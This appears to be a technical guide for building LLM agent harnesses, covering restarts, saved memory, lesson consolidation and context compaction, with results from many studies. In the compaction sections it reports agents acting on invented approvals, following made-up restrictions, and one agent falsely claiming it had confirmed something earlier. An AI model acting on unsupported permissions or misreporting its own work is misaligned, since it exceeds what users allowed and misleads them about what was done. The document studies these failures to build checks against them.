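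A restart also has to deal with what the agent has already changed. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused agents that had entered a wrong value in a planning task and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. With a note that named the error and gave the correct value, the new model got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% after a neutral note. When they instead rewrote the history to show the agent entering the correct value, but left the wrong one in place, the new model got 44% right, compared with 50% with the unedited history. The helpful note contained the answer, which a real harness may not have, but the harm from the false history doesn't depend on having the answer.

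In a second test, on simulated everyday apps, the researchers paused an agent just after it had changed a database. In some runs, they left the change in place but replaced the success message with a failure message. Where the change was a new row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% when the message was accurate. The same could happen if a restart erases the record of a payment. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), agents restored from a checkpoint in current frameworks can repeat payments they've already made.

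### What to log and when to restart

To see how errors build up, a builder needs more than a final pass or fail. Besides the exact input at each step, the harness should log:

- **The course of each error.** Duan and colleagues record when an error began, when the agent noticed it, if it did, and when it recovered. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites 1,794 annotated coding runs in which the first error usually came early and its symptoms much later. The last step before the symptoms may therefore be too late a point to restore.
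- **Whether the error is new or inherited.** A wrong total copied 50 times is one error with a long life, and correcting the total may be enough. Fifty separate arithmetic mistakes call for a different fix.
- **The share of the history taken up by failures.** Wang and colleagues divide the tokens in failed actions and their error messages by all tokens in the history.
- **Changes outside the window.** Payments, emails, file edits and database writes belong in a log that survives the restart.
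- **The attempt number, and what that attempt could see of earlier ones.** Without this, nobody can separate contamination from task difficulty.

A single error isn't a good reason to restart, since agents often recover within a few steps. But *Failure as a Process* found that most failed coding runs continued long after success had become impossible. It recommends that an agent reconsider its diagnosis once a repair takes much longer than successful repairs usually do. Developers can set that limit from logged recoveries. If 90% of an agent's successful recoveries take six steps or fewer, the harness could intervene after ten steps without a recovery.

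The right response also depends on the error. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) distinguishes temporary failures, where the agent should repeat the call if that's safe, from calls with a wrong input, which it should correct. If the agent lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user. When Woo and colleagues replaced the failed call with a note describing it, Llama models often didn't stop when they should have. Keeping the call and adding the note in a new message avoided this.

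A clean restart makes the most sense when the agent keeps returning to the same plan, or when its history contains many false statements that are hard to correct one by one. The harness should first restore the files and databases, or check their actual state if it can't undo the changes. It should then give the new attempt the original requirements, the external actions already completed, and a short account of what the agent tried and what happened.

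This account should stick to facts, because agents often misjudge why they failed. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) examined 24 accounts that agents wrote after failing a visual puzzle. All 24 blamed problems with carrying out or observing the moves, 15 recommended continuing the failed plan, and none proposed a different one. Requiring the agent to change something therefore helps too. Xie and colleagues told GPT-6.1-Sol to write a brief factual note after each failure and to change at least one important choice in the next attempt. These instructions, together with others to test its assumptions and recheck finished steps, raised success within three attempts from 75% to 90%.

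That agent kept its full history. A harness called RPent combined similar rules with a fresh session and a written summary after each failed attempt, and it reached 84% with the same model. A fresh window can work well if the agent keeps the facts, but neither result isolates the effect of clearing the window. Some lessons are also worth keeping beyond the session. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) reports that 76.9% of repairs with a saved lesson still worked when the agent faced the task again, compared with 52.4% after plain retrying.

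To test whether restarts help an agent, a builder can collect its failed attempts, restore the same starting state, and retry each one separately with no history, with the full history, and with a factual note. Ye and colleagues estimate that detecting a 10-point difference would take roughly 50 to 100 tasks that the agent has failed at least once. Adding tasks helps more than retrying each failure more times, because retries of the same failure tend to end the same way.

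## Tracing how errors build up through saved memory

A wrong result in saved memory can outlast the session that produced it. The agent can retrieve it weeks later for a similar task, copy it, and save the copy too.

### Saved results become examples

Many agents store each finished task as a pair consisting of the request and what the agent did. When a new request arrives, the harness finds the most similar stored requests and puts their pairs in the context window as examples. The agent then does the task, and the harness stores the result as a new pair.

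A simple model shows how errors can build up in this loop. Suppose the agent follows one stored record per task, and makes a mistake 10% of the time if the record is right and 70% of the time if it's wrong. If a share w of the records is wrong, the error rate on the next batch of tasks is

e = 0.10 × (1 − w) + 0.70 × w = 0.10 + 0.60w

If the memory starts with no errors, the harness saves every result, and in each batch the agent learns from the previous batch's results, the error rate rises from 10% to 16%, then 19.6%, and levels off at 25%. If a check keeps 80% of the wrong results out of memory and lets all the right ones in, the error rate levels off at about 11.5%.

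Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested whether agents copy their records. They used three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini: one wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. The more closely a new request resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. They also compared four rules for what to save, starting each agent with 100 to 180 records. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agent got right.

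| What the harness saves | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every result | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Results that a model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Results that match the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Two of the three agents did worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing. The strict check in the last row gave the best results for all three, but it used the benchmark's own answers. An agent in real use would need another check, such as software tests or a user's confirmation.

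To test whether wrong records caused the losses, Xiong and colleagues ran the driving agent again with an error-free memory. The harness retrieved the same records as before, but showed the agent the correct path instead of the stored one. When the harness saved everything, or whatever a model approved, the agent with ordinary memory fell further behind the one with error-free memory over time, as expected from the loop. With the strict check, the gap narrowed, and the agent with ordinary memory eventually did better.

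Deleting bad records also helped, if the harness could identify them. Xiong and colleagues removed a record once the agent had used it at least five times with poor results on average. With strict scoring, this raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a model did the scoring, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, so deleting records based on inaccurate scores can do more harm than keeping them.

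Many of the other records were simply redundant. With the strict check, deleting the ones that the hospital agent rarely retrieved cut its memory from 1,012 records to 302 with no loss of accuracy. Using both deletion rules left 248 records and an accuracy of 42.9%. (The published formula deletes a record only if it fails both tests. That would have left more records than either rule alone, so the experiment presumably deleted those that failed either one.)

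### Rewriting records into lessons

Many harnesses use consolidation, in which a model rewrites past records into shorter, more general lessons, instead of storing whole runs. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model does this repeatedly. The main test used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, which show pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and write it as a Python function.

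They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. They then gave the model each puzzle with its correct solution and had it update its lessons, one puzzle at a time, for ten rounds. With those lessons in its context, GPT-5.4 solved only 10 of the 19, or 52.6%. When it instead wrote its lessons from all 19 puzzles at once, it still solved 18 or 19. (The abstract gives 54% as the failure rate on these puzzles and the main text gives it as the success rate. The count of 10 in 19 fits the main text.)

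The drop from 100% exaggerates the damage, because the 19 puzzles were ones the model had already solved, perhaps sometimes by luck. In ten repetitions, the average was 55.8% with one-at-a-time updates and 70.0% when the model processed the puzzles together, so even the gentler method fell well short of 100%. A larger set of 33 puzzles, each of which GPT-5.4 had solved without memory in at least half of ten runs, gives a fairer baseline:

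| Memory | Average success | Solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after one round | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Lessons after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

Ten rounds of consolidation therefore lowered the score by about 20 points, not 47. But the last column shows that after one round, when the average had barely moved, GPT-5.4 never solved 11 of the puzzles in ten attempts. If it normally solved a puzzle half the time, it would fail ten times in a row only about once in 1,000 sets of attempts. Its success rate on the other 22 must have averaged about 83%, so the lessons made some puzzles much easier and others almost impossible.

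In the OpenCode harness, Zhang and colleagues also gave four newer models full control over their memory, including the freedom to revise or delete anything. The table shows the models' accuracy on 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

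All four models improved and then got worse. Some of the decline is expected, since each peak is the best of several noisy measurements. GPT-5.5's initial gain was also only one puzzle. GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each lost 11 puzzles from their peaks, which is harder to explain by noise. Claude Sonnet 5 still did better at the end than it did without memory. The test didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra.

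Mixing tasks seems to speed up the damage. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, GPT-5.4-mini worked through 15 tasks in turn. One version wrote lessons from the current task only, while the other consolidated lessons from everything so far. The cumulative version finished 203 points behind, apparently in total across all the tasks, which would be about 14 points per task. Based on a model's labels, the cumulative version also accumulated overgeneral lessons about five times as fast and useless lessons about 20 times as fast. This supports giving each family of tasks its own slot for skills.

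### How correct solutions turn into bad lessons

Zhang and colleagues identify three causes: the model groups the wrong experiences together, drops the conditions under which a lesson holds, or fits its lessons too closely to the few cases it has seen.

Grouping different kinds of tasks together can produce a misleading lesson. The puzzles came from six families, each with its own rule for which objects to change. In one run, GPT-5.4 went through 19 puzzles from all six families ten times and ended up with a single lesson, which was to treat the largest object as a frame, erase the frame and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside. A new puzzle only required erasing every object of one colour. GPT-5.4 wrote a function that passed all ten test grids when it had no memory, but with the lesson it mistook an object of that colour for a frame, erased too much, and passed none.

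The model could tell the families apart when it had time. Allowed to choose when to consolidate, it eventually stored clean examples of all six, but only after seeing 568 puzzles. It often merged different families when it had to write lessons after every eight puzzles.

Repeated rewriting can remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. In ALFWorld, the simulated home, some tasks require the agent to examine an object under a lamp. GPT-5.4 wrote an initial set of lessons, and the much smaller GPT-5-nano then rewrote them 200 times as new runs came in. By the end, 21 of the 38 lessons included the advice to "always illuminate targets with the desklamp", although only 8 of the 48 test tasks involved a lamp. The rewrites also dropped a useful tip that the agent can cool or clean an object without first putting it inside the appliance. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, successes fell from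 41 of 48 tasks to 22, only three more than without memory. A stronger model might have rewritten the lessons more carefully.

**Overfitting to a narrow stream.** When Zhang and colleagues kept feeding the model puzzles from one family, it still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. An ALFWorld lesson was also too specific. It was meant for any task that involved heating an object and putting it somewhere, but it only described putting a hot mug in a cabinet, and these tasks can also end at a countertop or a shelf. That lesson came from a mixed stream of tasks, so lessons can become too specific even when the agent's experience is varied.

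Zhang and colleagues then varied what GPT-5.4 could see and change when it updated its lessons. These are its scores after 400 updates, with one new puzzle per update:

| How the model updates its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Adds lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons, but never rewrites them | 64.0% |
| Adds lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
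| Keeps the solved puzzles and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

Rewriting is reported to be the most damaging single step, but forbidding it gained only 7 points. Also hiding the old lessons from the model gained another 20 points, which suggests that early mistakes shape the lessons it writes later. This effect may matter only when updates are frequent, because hiding the old lessons didn't help when the model processed eight puzzles at a time.

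Old lessons can also influence new ones through the agent's actions. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle called error reproduction. The agent follows a faulty lesson, the harness stores the resulting run, and a model later draws the same faulty lesson from that run. Deleting the original lesson doesn't break the cycle, because the run is still stored. Wang and colleagues found associations between older and newer lessons that fit this account, but these don't prove that the older lessons caused the newer ones.

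### Raw records against lessons

The best memory in the puzzle test contained no lessons. Zhang and colleagues found much the same in ALFWorld, where GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 51.6% of the time without memory, 91.1% with records of all earlier runs, and between 57.1% and 75.3% with memory consolidated by three published methods. A model had condensed each run into its own record, without merging the records. A shorter context can't explain their advantage, since the records contain more text than the lessons drawn from them.

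However, lessons sometimes work better than records. In AppWorld, where agents carry out everyday tasks through simulated apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with one kind of lesson and at most 70% with records.

Agents that could choose between keeping, deleting and consolidating records mostly kept them. In the main puzzle experiment, they solved more puzzles than agents that had to consolidate at every step, and agents that couldn't write lessons at all did at least as well. But over ten repetitions, having a choice didn't consistently help. Agents with a choice scored 49.0% with one puzzle per update, compared with 43.2% for agents forced to consolidate, but 39.8% with eight puzzles per update, compared with 47.8%. The evidence for keeping records is therefore stronger than the evidence for letting the agent decide when to consolidate.

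Raw records can't accumulate forever, though. In one of Zhang and colleagues' prompts, 400 puzzles with their solutions took up about 250,000 tokens. At that rate, roughly 1,600 puzzles would fill a million-token window. A harness can search for a few relevant records instead of loading them all, but the store still grows, and the agent has to work out the general rule from the records again each time. Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need some form of abstraction.

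One compromise is to store the records and write lessons only for immediate use. The harness built by Wang and colleagues retrieves past runs and either shows them to the agent or has a model turn them into guidance for the current task, then discards the guidance afterwards. Across three models and three benchmarks, agents succeeded an average of 59.9% of the time with this method, compared with 53.5% with stored records, 49.0% with stored lessons and 49.3% with both. The method also learns which kind of guidance works best for similar tasks, so discarding the guidance may not account for the whole gain.

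Another approach is to keep the lessons but link each one to the run it came from. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote up to three lessons per run, which were never merged or rewritten. The agent could open the original run if a lesson lacked detail, conflicted with another, or came from a failed attempt. Average scores on eight sets of tasks were 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links. So lessons can help a good deal when they aren't repeatedly rewritten. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, also recommends keeping links to the evidence by default when memories are consolidated.

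Better consolidators may also be possible. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) describes one that learns how to consolidate instead of relying on a prompt alone. On one type of task, comparing animals' lifespans, it matched a rival system's success rate of 50.0% with a memory 24.5 times smaller. The rival also used consolidation, so this result doesn't measure how either would compare with raw records.

### Rules that stop being true

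Even an accurate memory can cause errors if circumstances change. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) studies this in games that come without instructions. Each game has several levels, and a rule that works on one level may fail on the next. The agent stored what it learned in scripts and notes, while the harness kept a complete log of every action and result.

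In one game, the player has to bring two markers together with mirrored controls. The direction that works on level 4 is reversed on level 5, and reversed again on level 6. In all three runs with Claude Opus 5, the agent carried the level 4 direction into level 5. Checking the rule against the level 4 log wouldn't have revealed the error, because the rule was correct on that level.

In two of the runs, the agent then replaced the fixed direction in its script with a parameter that it had to supply each time it ran the script. On level 6 it tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions. In the third run it only changed the stored value, so the script was right for level 5 but wrong again for level 6.

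These are three runs of one game, and the agent that failed twice still went on to clear all 183 levels in the benchmark. But the repair also makes sense for ordinary work. Suppose an agent learns from the sales report that the fourth quarter ends in January. If it saves "Q4 ends in January," the note will be wrong for a client with a different financial year. It would do better to save "Look up when this client's financial year ends," which applies to any client.

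The agents never made this repair in their notes; they recorded the direction for each level as a fact, not as something to check on every new level. When they found a mistake, they usually added a correction and left the old claim in place. In another game, the notes contained a correct description of the player, then a wrong "correction", then the first description again. The agent could settle such contradictions by consulting the log.

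An earlier agent relied on summaries of its history instead. It guessed from a bar on the screen that it had a limited number of moves, filed the guess under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS", and treated it as fact from then on. A harness can reduce this risk by recording, for each saved claim, whether the agent observed or inferred it and which task it applied to.

### Finding the memory behind an error

An agent that fails with memory might also have failed without it, so Lee and colleagues examined 355 failures on tasks that their agent had solved three times out of three without memory. Using a model as a judge, they traced 52% of these failures to something in memory, most often an incorrect lesson, and found no link to memory in the rest.

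They also measured how often the agent failed tasks that it usually solved without memory. It failed 9.7% of these tasks when they reran it without memory, 6.5% with lessons alone, and 4.5% with linked lessons. As with task switching, a builder needs a rerun without memory to see how much of the failure rate is due to chance.

Removing one memory at a time can help identify which one is causing errors. Zhang and colleagues did this with eight stored procedures for WebShop, the online shopping benchmark. One procedure was to keep turning to the next page of results until a suitable product appeared, but it didn't define "suitable". When they removed it, GPT-5.4-mini turned the page 181 times instead of 421, and made 14 perfect purchases in 50 attempts instead of 7. The difference in purchases could be chance, but the drop in page turns is what we'd expect if the procedure was making the agent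 page through results needlessly.

The harness should also save a copy of the memory before each update and test the new version on a fixed set of tasks. In one ALFWorld run, a single update merged 50 lessons into one, and Qwen3.5-27B's successes fell from 37 of 48 to 24. With a saved copy, a builder could have undone that update.

To undo an older mistake, the harness must record which runs and earlier lessons the model used to write each lesson, in addition to the log of exact inputs, which shows which memories the agent had in its context during each run. With both records, if a note that the Q4 spreadsheet is up to date turns out to be false, the builder can find every run that relied on it and every lesson drawn from those runs.

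## Deciding what to delete or summarise

The context window fills up while the agent is still working, so the harness has to remove text before anyone knows which parts the agent will need again. Saved memory, by contrast, can stay on disk until the agent needs it.

### Five ways to make room

The table lists the options from the one that alters the history least to the one that alters it most.

| Method | What goes | What stays | Usual trigger |
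|---|---|---|---|
| Drop old tool outputs | Long results, such as file contents | The calls and everything the model wrote | The window is filling up |
| Drop old reasoning | The model's thinking before each action | Actions and their results | A step has finished |
| Fold a finished subtask | All the steps of that subtask | Its result and the rest of the history | The agent completes the subtask |
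| Summarise everything | Most or all of the history | A summary, often with the latest messages | The token count passes a threshold |
| Start afresh from a handover | The whole session | Standing instructions and a written handover | A planned break, or a run that keeps failing |

Many harnesses combine several of these. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop et al., 2026) compares the main coding agents. Codex summarises when the context reaches a threshold set for each model, and Gemini CLI when it reaches a percentage of the window that the user can change. Claude Code first tries steps that use less compute, such as compressing large tool outputs, and summarises only if they don't free enough space. OpenCode can also remove old tool outputs in a separate step from summarising.

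Old tool outputs are usually the safest thing to drop, because the agent can open a file or run a search again. That doesn't work if the file has since changed, or if repeating the call would send a second payment. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) cites *The Complexity Trap* (2025), which found that hiding old tool outputs matched model-written summaries in cost and success rate on SWE-bench Verified.

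Folding, which replaces a subtask's steps with its result, saves more space. If a subtask took 30 steps of 2,000 tokens each, replacing them with a 500-token result frees 59,500 tokens. A fold also covers only one subtask, so it is less likely to mix tasks than a summary of the whole session.

Deleting text from the middle of the history also means paying the full price again for everything after it. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, 150,000 tokens cost $1.20 to reprocess and $0.03 to read from the cache. It's therefore cheaper to delete old outputs in occasional large batches than one at every step.

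### Why no summary can serve every question

Tirmazi and colleagues compare compaction to a problem with two people. The first reads the whole history and writes a single message of limited length, without knowing what question the second will be asked. The second has to answer that question from the message alone.

The paper's central theorem is that, for any set of possible questions and any accepted error rate, the shortest compaction that works is exactly as long as the shortest message that works. The proof is short because the two problems have the same parts. The summariser corresponds to the writer, and the model that later reads the summary corresponds to the other person. Mathematicians have already worked out how long the message must be for many kinds of question, so the theorem gives minimum lengths for compactions that no improvement in the model can reduce.

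Suppose an agent learns which of eight software packages a project uses, and the user may later ask about any one of them. A summary with room for seven yes/no marks can take only 128 forms, but there are 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of packages, so at least two combinations must share a summary. If the user asks about a package on which those two differ, the agent gives the same answer in both cases, and in one of them it's wrong. The summary therefore needs eight marks, one for each package. If the user said which package they would ask about before the summary was written, one mark would be enough.

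Real projects use far more than eight packages. If a project uses 200 out of a million, an exact record needs at least 2,460 bits by the bound that Tirmazi and colleagues use, compared with 4,000 for a plain list of 20-bit identifiers. The user can't tell from a summary such as "about 200 packages, mostly for web development" whether the project uses a package with a newly discovered security flaw.

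Another test used Anthropic's compaction service with Claude Opus 4.8. The model was given 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, and told that later questions would only be about whether a given address was on the list. The summaries were about 1,800 characters long and mostly described the kinds of addresses. In three runs of 200 questions each, the model was wrong 50.5% to 55.5% of the time, no better than guessing. With the full list in the context window, it was wrong 2% of the time. A Bloom filter of the same size as the summaries, a compact data structure for checking whether an item is in a set, would have been wrong about a third of the time.

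Few agents need to remember 15,000 arbitrary addresses, but many need to know which of several hundred invoices they've already processed. The theorem applies only when the agent has to answer from the summary alone, so the solution is to keep the list in a file and put the file's location in the summary. It also covers only one compaction, and a long session may have many, each working from the previous summary. Codex warns its users that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

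A harness could instead wait for each question and summarise the full history with that question in mind. But Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that reducing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take over 26 minutes each time.

### Deleting past reasoning

*When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent still needs its reasoning after it has acted and seen the result. In the paper's selective method, a second model measures how predictable each paragraph of reasoning is. After each step, the harness deletes the most predictable 80% and keeps the actions and tool results. The table shows scores out of 100 for DeepSeek V4 Flash on 80 tasks in coding, office work, security and web use.

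| Past reasoning | Score | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 62.7 | 3.00 million |
| All deleted | 71.8 | 1.11 million |
| Selective deletion | 73.8 | 2.49 million |
| Random 5% of tokens deleted | 68.0 | 1.40 million |

The last row is a reason for caution, because deleting a random 5% of the reasoning seems to have raised the score by 5 points and halved the token use. Wang and colleagues attribute such jumps to the fact that a small edit can change everything the agent does next. An unusually poor run with the full history would also explain them.

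The gain was much smaller on the whole benchmark of 260 tasks, where selective deletion raised the score from 69.9 to 71.8. All of the improvement came from the 60 security tasks, where the score rose from 47.8 to 70.7. On the other 200 tasks, it fell by an average of 4.4 points. Selective deletion did better on 102 tasks and worse on 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance (approximate McNemar statistic 2.0). These results are good evidence that agents can lose much of their old reasoning without failing, but not that deletion improves their performance in general.

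The effect of deleting an agent's reasoning depends on whether the agent has recorded its conclusions elsewhere. In one office task, Wang and colleagues restored the same intermediate state each time and varied only which reasoning the agent kept. The agent scored 0.872 with either all of its reasoning or only the latest, 0.760 without the latest, and 0.675 with none, though a separate test of full deletion gave 0.815. In another test, the agent had already written its code to disk, and deleting the reasoning left the score unchanged at 0.759, but the agent wrote two and a half times as much new reasoning afterwards.

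An agent can need earlier results as much as earlier reasoning. In all nine runs where an error message was hidden after the agent had seen it, the agent ran the command again and got the same error. A harness should keep recent reasoning, and delete older reasoning only after the agent has written its conclusions in a file or a visible message.

### Costs that completion scores hide

An agent that loses information can look it up again, so it may finish as many tasks as before but do more work. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (Liu, 2026) measured this with three models on a simulated planning problem. The agent had 24 turns to complete ten tasks with hidden rules about their order and shared resources. Each model worked through ten versions of the problem. The table gives results for the harder setting, where "one fifth" means that the harness kept at most the most recent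 fifth of the history.

| Model | History kept | Tasks completed | Lookups per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | All | 80% | 21.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | One fifth | 85% | 63.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | All | 83% | 22.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | One fifth | 72% | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | One tenth | 66% | 63.2 |

GPT-5.5 made three times as many lookups after the deletion, but its completion score doesn't reflect this extra work. The score rose by 5 points, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.5 made about 82 tool calls within the limit of 24 turns, so it must often have made several calls in one turn. If each lookup had taken its own turn, the agent would probably have completed fewer tasks.

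The harness's choice of what to keep can matter more than the amount it keeps. Liu also replaced the deleted part with a list of the facts the agent had observed, within the same total length. DeepSeek then completed 83% of tasks with 19.5 lookups, compared with 80% and 19.0 lookups with the full history in the same batch of runs. A script extracted these facts from structured tool results; extracting them from emails or meeting notes would be harder.

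The extra lookups didn't appear in ALFWorld, the simulated home, where the agent can generally see the relevant objects again as it works. That comparison had 90 pairs of runs, but the agent completed only about 10% of tasks with either history, which left little room to detect a drop in completion. Builders should count repeated lookups in their own agent's logs, because the number of extra lookups depends on what the agent has to find again.

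### A decision lost in compaction

Woolford and Suzuki studied a loss of information that an agent can't easily repair by looking things up. In a real coding session, Qwen3.8-27B was writing an extension for Pi, a coding harness, to keep stray line breaks out of text copied with the mouse. The agent had decided to intercept Pi's copy function but hadn't written any code when its context window filled up. After compaction, it told the user that this was impossible and built a workaround.

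The researchers restored the session to the moment before compaction and let it continue many times, changing only the method of compaction:

| Method | Runs that kept the original plan |
|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 |
| Woolford's own method, which keeps the user's messages and the agent's visible prose word for word | 24 of 35 |
| pi-vcc, which builds a digest by fixed rules | 12 of 35 |
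| Pi's default summary, written by the model | 13 of 35 |

Woolford's method also shortens tool calls, removes tool outputs and reasoning, tells the agent what kinds of material are missing, and provides a tool for searching the full history. A version that couldn't recover the old reasoning kept the plan in 40 of 70 runs. With GPT-6.1 Terra, that version kept the plan in 14 of 20 runs, while Pi's default summary kept it in none of 20.

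The differences are large, and the researchers registered their main tests in advance. But all the runs concern one decision in one session, so they can't show how often compaction loses a plan in general. The researchers also chose that session because pi-vcc had failed in it, which may make pi-vcc look worse than it usually is.

The agent had concluded that an extension could intercept copying, but it had recorded this only in its reasoning, which Pi doesn't show to the summariser. In 26 of the 35 default runs with Qwen, the summary wrongly stated as fact that an extension couldn't do this. One agent then wrote, "I confirmed earlier there's no public API", although it hadn't. Some agents overcame a wrong summary by rereading the code, and the summary's wording had no clear link to whether a Qwen run kept the plan. With Terra, every summary presented the work as a finished investigation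 that had found no way to intercept copying.

A summary should record the answer to a settled question and the evidence for it. If it records only that the question was in doubt, the agent may work through it again and reach a different answer.

### Two reports in one summary

Compaction relieves saturation but can create interference, as with the merged Q4 summary described earlier. In a fuller version of that example, the agent working on the sales and engineering reports has 180,000 tokens of history, including these facts:

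| | Sales report | Engineering report |
|---|---|---|
| File | sales_q4.xlsx | hours_q4.xlsx |
| December figure | $421,000, corrected by the user | 1,947.5 hours |
| Format | Nearest thousand dollars | Half-days |
| Permission | The agent may email it to finance | The user must read it before anyone else |
| Deadline | Friday | Wednesday |
| Still to do | Charts | Averages |

The harness might replace the history with this summary:

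> The agent is preparing the Q4 reports, which are due Friday. The December figure in the Q4 spreadsheet has been corrected. Figures should be rounded to half-days. The user approved an email to finance. The charts and averages still need to be done.

Every statement here is true of at least one report, so a check for false statements would find nothing wrong. But an agent that continues with the engineering report could miss the Wednesday deadline and email the report to finance before the user has read it.

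If the harness used the table as its summary instead, the agent would see which deadline and which permission apply to each report. The table is longer than the merged summary but still tiny compared with 180,000 tokens. The labels take almost no space, since labelling each of 12 facts with one of two tasks takes only 12 bits, by the same counting as in the package example.

Labelling facts by task still leaves the other task's facts in the context window, where the model can use one by mistake. Keeping a separate record for each task reduces that risk.

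None of these studies merged two real tasks in a summary, so the example shows how the error could happen but not how often it does. In the closest test, Liu replaced some facts in the agent's list with invented ones about nonexistent tasks and resources. Over 20 versions of the planning problem, DeepSeek's lookups rose from 20.4 to 31.9 per run, which was more than it made with no list. Its completion rate didn't change significantly. Over ten versions, GPT-5.5 also made more lookups, but still fewer than with no list. With a much shorter list, the invented facts had no clear effect on either model's lookups.

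A summary that merges two real tasks could lead an agent to take wrong actions as well as waste lookups. If a summary includes an invented resource, the agent can discover that it doesn't exist, but a real deadline from another report is harder to catch because nothing about it looks wrong.

### Checks after compaction

Summaries can also add permissions and rules that nobody gave. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) had two small open models do simulated office and coding tasks, and kept a separate record of what each agent was allowed to do. Partway through, the harness replaced the history with the model's own handover summary. Of 2,138 summaries, 15 contained an approval that the record didn't support and 39 contained an unsupported restriction. The true numbers may be higher, because the reviewers read only summaries that a script had flagged.

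In one case, a manager had approved a name change and then withdrawn the approval. The handover included only the approval, and the next agent made the change in two of four runs. When Chu replaced such false approvals with neutral text, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. Chu decided to combine those runs after seeing the results, and the drop was smaller in a later set, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. Removing false restrictions had no significant effect in the planned test, where agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original handover and 119 with the edited one.

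Part of the problem came from the standing instructions. Chu replaced the sentence "Some actions need approval" with one explaining where approval requirements come from. On new tasks, the share of handovers containing unsupported restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, while agents asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before.

After each compaction, the harness should check five things against its stored log:

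1. The goal of each task should match the user's original request and any later corrections. The safest way is to copy these messages from the log word for word, since a summariser can change their meaning.
2. Every constraint that still applies should be present. Prohibitions need particular care, because Woolford and Suzuki cite research in which agents lost track of rules against an action faster than rules that required one.
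3. Each approval should name the person who gave it, the action and the exact target, and it should still be valid. The harness should also check the log before it carries out a restricted action, so that a false approval in the summary can't authorise anything.
4. Unfinished work should include plans the agent has chosen but not started, failures the user has reported, and questions that are still open. For finished work, the harness can check the files or run the tests.
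5. Every fact, file, deadline and permission should name the task it belongs to.

A script can handle the copied messages and the approvals. For the rest, the harness can give a fresh copy of the model only the new summary and ask it questions with known answers, such as "Which file contains the corrected December revenue?" or "May the agent email the engineering report?" If an answer is wrong, the harness should rewrite the summary from the old history. It therefore needs to start compaction early enough that the old history still fits in the context window.

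Builders can also test a compaction method before relying on it. They can save real sessions just before compaction, continue each one many times with and without compaction, and compare completed tasks, repeated lookups and whether the agent kept its plan. Woolford and Suzuki calculated that 35 runs per method would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 40% and 70%. Spreading the runs over many sessions gives a better estimate of how the method performs in general.

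## Keeping a separate record for each task

If the agent keeps a separate record for each report, the engineering report's Wednesday deadline isn't in the context window while the agent works on the sales report, so the model can't apply that deadline to the wrong report.

### The procedure

Suppose the agent has been working on the engineering report when the user writes, "Add the December chart to the sales report." The harness would then do five things:

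1. Identify the task. The message names the sales report, so the harness assigns it to that record. If no existing task matched, it would open a new one.
2. Select the history. The harness takes the messages, actions and tool results for the sales report from its log and leaves out those for the engineering report.
3. Load the task's goals, constraints and progress. A short note gives the corrected figure of $421,000, the rounding rule, the Friday deadline and the charts still to do.
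4. Leave shared instructions visible. A rule such as "never email anyone outside the company" applies to both reports, so it belongs in neither record. Claude Code users write such rules in files called CLAUDE.md, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*.
5. Save changes to that task's record only. Once the chart is finished, the harness updates the sales record and leaves the engineering record as it was.

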